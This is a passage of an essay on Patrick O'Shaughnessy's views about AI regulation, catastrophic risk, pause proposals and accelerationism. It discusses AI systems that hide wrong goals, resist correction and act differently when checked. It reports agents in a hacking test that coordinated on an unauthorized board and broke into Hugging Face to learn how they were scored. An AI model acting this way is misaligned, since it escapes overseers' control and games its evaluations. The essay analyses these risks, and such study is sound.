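The best reply to this objection is that defenders have the same tools. Chau told O'Shaughnessy that people count the hacks AI makes possible and forget those it will prevent. He gave no figures, but the point is reasonable, since a company can use an open model to find its own weak points before an attacker does. The reply doesn't extend to abuse images, because no defensive use of the model undoes the harm to a child whose face appears in one.

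O'Shaughnessy is particularly worried about persuasion. He had seen a report that language models persuade most people better than humans do, and he asked what would happen if his greatest enemy had one. He suggested giving everyone a free phone app that marks fake videos as they appear. It would catch careless fakes, but a determined forger could download the same app and adjust a video until it passed. He raised a similar problem with Chau's AI-assisted journalism, asking why an opponent with equally good tools wouldn't bury the evidence under more documents. Chau said he had no real solution except to use more AI.

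Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Stability AI did with sexual images. This is a better safeguard than a filter that users can delete, because to undo the omission they would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. But much of the material that helps a model attack computers also helps it defend them, so leaving it out makes the model worse at defense too.

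### Approval before release

Suppose an American law required developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. O'Shaughnessy didn't discuss such a law with Ritholtz, Chau or Howard, but his capture argument gives a reason to ask who would bear the burden. Every applicant would have to pay for tests and lawyers, then wait for a decision. The largest labs could do this easily. A startup that builds products on somebody else's model would have nothing to submit if the law exempted modified copies. The burden would fall hardest on smaller developers trying to catch up with the leaders, especially those that want to publish their weights.

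Open developers would have a further disadvantage even if nobody lobbied against them. A closed company can promise the regulator that it will monitor its users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open developer can't, so a cautious official would approve the closed model more readily. Over time, requiring approval could produce the market that O'Shaughnessy fears, with a few companies controlling the best models and watching how people use them.

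An open model cannot be withdrawn once it is published, which is also the strongest argument for requiring approval before release. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the regulator can block it only before publication. Fire extinguishers are a poor analogy here, because they are used after a fire has started. Approval would be less effective against foreign models. A Chinese developer could still publish its weights, as DeepSeek did, and an attacker abroad could download them whatever American law required. The rule would also not cover models that developers are still testing or using privately, because it applies only at release.

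O'Shaughnessy might accept an approval process like the one in Howard's plan for power lines, which limits an environmental review to 50 pages and three months. A named official then decides, and the courts check only whether the official exceeded their authority. After hearing this and Howard's other reforms, O'Shaughnessy told him, "You've got my vote." A similar limit on AI reviews would reduce the harm from waiting, though three months is a long time in this industry. To remove the bias toward closed models, the regulator would also have to assess how much danger an open release adds to what people can already download, and approve it if it adds very little.

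## Catastrophic risk, calls for a pause and the accelerationists

An approval rule helps only if developers can keep a dangerous model under control until an official has examined it. People who worry about catastrophic risk doubt that developers will always manage this. O'Shaughnessy has replied to them briefly, in interviews that were mostly about other topics.

### How people could lose control

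Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has argued for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post about the book with the same title, Scott Aaronson summarizes their warning that an AI might soon exceed human abilities and then kill everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with".

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, starts his argument in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (Greenberg, 2023) from the point that humans dominate other animals because they are cleverer, not because they are stronger. There is no obvious reason why machines should stop improving at exactly the human level. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a capable system, which nobody can do with a person.

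Developers choose a way of scoring a language model's answers rather than specifying its goals directly, and training adjusts the model's numbers until it scores well. Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an interview with Soares, calls such systems "grown" rather than "crafted". If human graders reward a model for good answers, it may learn to give good answers, or it may learn to give answers that graders like. The two look the same in training except where the graders make mistakes, so developers can't easily tell which the model has learned.

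An AI system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money and computers. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to hide that goal and resist correction, even if it had no hostility toward people. If it were also better than people at planning and hacking, they might not be able to stop it.

All of this is uncertain. Developers may learn to set goals reliably before they build systems that could overpower people, and future systems may not pursue long-term goals at all. Someone who doubts one step can reasonably think the danger is small, but would need much more evidence to dismiss it altogether.

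### O'Shaughnessy's replies

O'Shaughnessy came closest to answering this argument in *How I Learned To Stop Worrying and Love The Allocation Economy*, an Infinite Loops conversation with Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every. ChatGPT's advanced voice mode was new at the time, which suggests they spoke in the second half of 2024. O'Shaughnessy began by admitting to "a little bit of trepidation" about the world ahead, and some 90 minutes later said he was "not Panglossian about this at all". He expected AI to create new problems, but hoped they would be better than the old ones and that AI would help solve them. He also admitted that he and Shipper had skipped the downsides, "of which there are many".

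O'Shaughnessy accepts much of the step about capability. He told Ritholtz in May 2024 that AI was then the worst it would ever be. He told Shipper that work made by AI alone would get better and that he believed in human plus machine "for now". The partnership may therefore not last, and he told neither man what he expected to come after it.

O'Shaughnessy has no answer to the question of goals, but two conversations show his attitude. A friend who worked in machine learning once told him that he could build a system that would predict what would happen, when and how, but not why. The friend thought that people's desire to know why would hold AI back, but that O'Shaughnessy would love it anyway. Shipper similarly argued that psychologists have failed for 150 years to explain depression, so they might do better to predict who will get it and which treatment will work. O'Shaughnessy completely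 agreed, though he added that people need both analysis and intuition.

This is a sensible attitude to a stock-picking model, because the investor can check its record and cap losses by limiting the stake. But two AI agents may have equally good records for different reasons, one because it wants to help and the other because it expects somebody to check, and their behavior could diverge as soon as the checking stops. Shipper thought researchers might find explanations inside the models, which are easier to inspect than brains. Finding them would help a great deal with safety, but only if people still care about the explanation.

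O'Shaughnessy answers concerns about control by comparing AI to fire, as he also did with Shipper. Fire, however, can't make plans, learn how the fire department works, or change its behavior during an inspection. His hope that AI will solve the problems it causes is more promising, since one model can monitor another for signs of trouble. But developers would have to trust the monitoring model, which they would have trained by the same methods.

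His fear that a few people will control AI also conflicts with the fear that nobody will. A company can run a panopticon only if it can control its AI. If companies can do that, open weights spread the power more widely, but otherwise they produce more copies that nobody can recall. Much of the disagreement between O'Shaughnessy and the doomers therefore depends on how well developers can set a model's goals, which he didn't discuss with Ritholtz or Shipper.

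O'Shaughnessy judges new technology by comparing it with what people actually have. After his mother-in-law caught Covid, he visited her in a rehabilitation facility and passed a woman who kept repeating, "Would somebody please help me?" He suggested giving such patients an AI companion, perhaps one that imitated their children. People were horrified and said the family should be there. He answered that the families weren't coming, so the choice was between a machine and nobody.

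That is a good way to think about lonely patients, because if the companion makes them unhappy, staff can take it away. It's less useful for a harm that nobody can undo. O'Shaughnessy likes to say that most people are "deterministic thinkers living in a probabilistic world". By that standard, he needs to estimate how likely catastrophe is to support his belief that the good uses of AI will vastly outweigh the bad, because even a small chance of everyone's death could outweigh very large benefits. He gave no estimate to Ritholtz or Shipper.

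In June 2023 O'Shaughnessy interviewed the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan about *AI 2041*, a book of ten stories that Chen wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, the former president of Google China. He recommended the book to Ritholtz the following year. Infinite Loops' *Chen Qiufan — AI 2041* (2023) describes the book's thesis as the idea that AI will transform our lives "but we remain masters of our fate". This implies that humans will not lose control of AI, but the stories only illustrate the thesis and are not evidence for it.

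In November 2023 O'Shaughnessy's guest was Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher. They discussed eight possible futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The titles Infinite Loops gave these futures range from "Balrog Awakened", after the demon that Tolkien's dwarves disturb by digging too deep, to "CEV Super Intelligence", after coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. O'Shaughnessy chose the episode for re-release in September 2025, and Infinite Loops quotes him as saying that it and another old episode were still among his favorite conversations. So he enjoys thinking about extreme outcomes, but this is little evidence of how likely he thinks they are.

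### Many small agents

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that he expected AI products to take the form of many small agents. That could be an answer to the catastrophic-risk argument, although he didn't offer it as one.

If he is right, the danger should be smaller in some ways. An agent that only books restaurants needs just a calendar and a phone line, so it can't do much harm if it goes wrong. Its owner can replace it without disrupting anything else. Agents from different developers would also be less likely to share a fault, which fits his belief that a mix of minds does better than one.

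But the argument requires only that AI working toward the wrong goal be capable enough that people can't stop it. Many agents could meet that condition by cooperating, without a single powerful model. They could also be less specialized than they look, because a company may sell one general model as a travel agent, a bookkeeper and a programmer, with different instructions for each. Any fault in the model would then appear in all of them.

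Agents can also do harm without cooperating. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes, as automated trading programs, each doing a narrow job, reacted to one another's orders. The show notes Infinite Loops published for O'Shaughnessy's February 2024 conversation with the writer Rohit Krishnan include "The Flash Crash Scenario", but don't give either man's view of it. The history partly supports O'Shaughnessy's faith in fire extinguishers, since American regulators soon introduced automatic trading halts for individual stocks. But exchanges can halt trading because they run the market, and no one has that control over the whole internet, where AI agents work.

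In July 2026 a large group of agents did cooperate. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

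This is strong evidence against relying on the number of agents for safety. The protection that many small agents offer depends on keeping them apart, and OpenAI failed to do that in its own test. The agents' apparent motive also resembles the worry about training, because they were supposed to demonstrate a skill but many sought information about their score.

The incident doesn't show that O'Shaughnessy's forecast was wrong. The agents were all hacking agents from one company taking a hacking test, while he had in mind personal assistants with different jobs and owners. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, and a more varied group might have produced more refusals. The agents also did not escape human control permanently. But they coordinated against a real company without anyone telling them to, and a person whose restaurant-booking agent had joined in might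 never have noticed.

Shipper's idea of an "allocation economy", which O'Shaughnessy shares, makes this harder to ignore. Shipper thinks most people will come to work like managers, deciding what to delegate to AI and when to check on it. He says every new manager gets this wrong at first. A person with five agents might learn to supervise them well, but nobody can read all the messages from 1,200 agents, so other software would have to do most of the monitoring.

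### The case for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs refused. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit.

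Emad Mostaque signed the letter as chief executive of Stability AI while O'Shaughnessy was the company's executive chairman. Mostaque's signature is not evidence of what O'Shaughnessy thought of the letter, and O'Shaughnessy didn't mention it to Ritholtz or Shipper. Stability would have lost little from the pause, since its best-known product was an image generator and the letter was aimed at the companies training the largest models.

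O'Shaughnessy did tell Shipper that he had "a really hard time with" one sort of argument, which came from people he called the "Lunatic Fringe". His example was "a certain someone calling for strikes on GPU facilities", the data centers where companies train AI. He almost certainly meant Yudkowsky. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and said that countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data center that violated it.

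A person can find that proposal frightening, as O'Shaughnessy evidently does, without rejecting a pause. The open letter did not mention force. The pause it proposed would not have affected existing models, so artists could have kept using Stable Diffusion and O'Shaughnessy could have kept asking ChatGPT to criticize his ideas. The main drawback would have been a six-month delay to whatever the next models made possible, including any medical discoveries.

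Accelerationists think this loss is larger than it looks. On the podcast The Last Invention, they treat existential risk as a portfolio, in which AI adds one danger but reduces the total by helping with others, for example through a better vaccine against the next pandemic. The comparison should appeal to O'Shaughnessy, a former fund manager, but it also shows a weakness in the argument, because a portfolio protects an investor only if no single holding can wipe out the others. If AI could do that kind of damage, the accelerationists would have to show that the dangers it removes are bigger than the one it adds.

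O'Shaughnessy's own views suggest a different objection to a pause. Enforcing one would mean monitoring every large computing center and deciding who may train what, which would give a few officials the kind of power over AI that he doesn't want a few companies to have. The US government's ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable in June 2026 lends some support to this objection. Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the ban as proof that governments can pause AI, even though he called the reasoning behind it boneheaded. But a government with that power can also stop a harmless model for a bad reason. The precedent was limited, though, because Anthropic introduced a new version of Fable that November.

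A company can avoid the enforcement problem by pausing on its own, as Anthropic did later that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

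In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Anthropic's competitors can keep training in the meantime, and its own researchers haven't stopped work.

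This result weakens the case for one company pausing to buy time for everyone. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used them to fix a serious weakness in its own systems. The estimate is much less relevant to the 2023 letter, which called for a pause four times as long at every lab. That pause would have gained far more time, but it needed agreement from companies that had strong reasons to keep going. Yudkowsky doubts that even a few years would be enough to solve alignment, and has put his hope in making people more intelligent.

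### O'Shaughnessy and the accelerationists

O'Shaughnessy neither adopted nor rejected the e/acc label in his conversations with Ritholtz and Shipper. The movement came up in his March 2024 interview with Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, which studies AI and philosophy. The topics in Infinite Loops' *Brendan McCord — AI and the Philosophy of Technology* (2024) include "The Religious Nature of the E/Acc Movement". That sounds like a criticism, but it could have been McCord's. O'Shaughnessy's own statements about AI are a better guide to his views, and they put him fairly close to the investor Marc Andreessen and far from the founders of e/acc.

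Two of the movement's founders, writing as Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and Bayeslord, set out its ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favors systems that are good at finding and using energy, so life, intelligence and markets tend to grow, and people should help them. They call this following the "will of the universe". Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that the growth is good, just as the universe's tendency toward disorder doesn't oblige people to create more of it.

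Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, cares more about what growth does for people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he argues that technology is the main source of rising living standards and can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. O'Shaughnessy's hope that AI will fix its own problems is a milder version of this. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Jezos and Bayeslord, as well as David Deutsch, Buckminster Fuller and Ludwig von Mises, all three of whom O'Shaughnessy likes to cite. But O'Shaughnessy usually talks about particular people, such as a filmmaker without connections or a patient without visitors. He told Shipper that the growth that matters most to human beings is the growth of their minds.

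They differ more over speed. Acceleration is e/acc's central aim. Andreessen also calls himself an accelerationist in the manifesto, and says that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. O'Shaughnessy wants his company to use AI in everything it does, but he didn't tell Ritholtz or Shipper that the technology should develop as fast as possible. He expects most people to take years to get used to it and prefers not to push them. His wife, a photographer, was "one of the original AI haters". He waited until she asked whether his models could suggest improvements to her pictures, then happily installed one on her computer.

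O'Shaughnessy and the accelerationists disagree most sharply about what should become of human beings. Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies. Someone who believes this might see machines replacing people as a success, but O'Shaughnessy couldn't, because his whole case rests on what AI does for the people who use it. He likes a friend's suggestion that AI should stand for "intelligence amplification". He should therefore be more troubled than they are by the argument about catastrophic risk.

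Andreessen sides with O'Shaughnessy and answers the doomers directly, which O'Shaughnessy doesn't. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Because it isn't alive and didn't evolve to fight for survival, he thinks it has no motive to kill anyone. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive, and he misses the strongest version of the doomers' argument, in which an AI resists people because they are in the way of its task.

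O'Shaughnessy, Andreessen and Verdon differ little on openness. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI and warns that large companies will use safety rules to form a cartel. In December 2023, Verdon similarly told the podcaster Lex Fridman that concentrating AI in a few hands was itself a danger. O'Shaughnessy agrees about the danger, but he also wants the person running an AI to be accountable, which could put some limits on what people do with open models.

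O'Shaughnessy also trusts the state more than the accelerationists do. The e/acc founders would rather leave the direction of progress to markets. Both he and Andreessen dislike the precautionary principle, which Andreessen's manifesto names as an enemy. Andreessen does want governments to help defend against the misuse of AI and to compete with China, but O'Shaughnessy would accept more regulation at home. He supports the Clean Water Act and was open to a law on undisclosed features in AI devices. They differ most clearly over universal basic income, which O'Shaughnessy wants to see tried and Andreessen says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".
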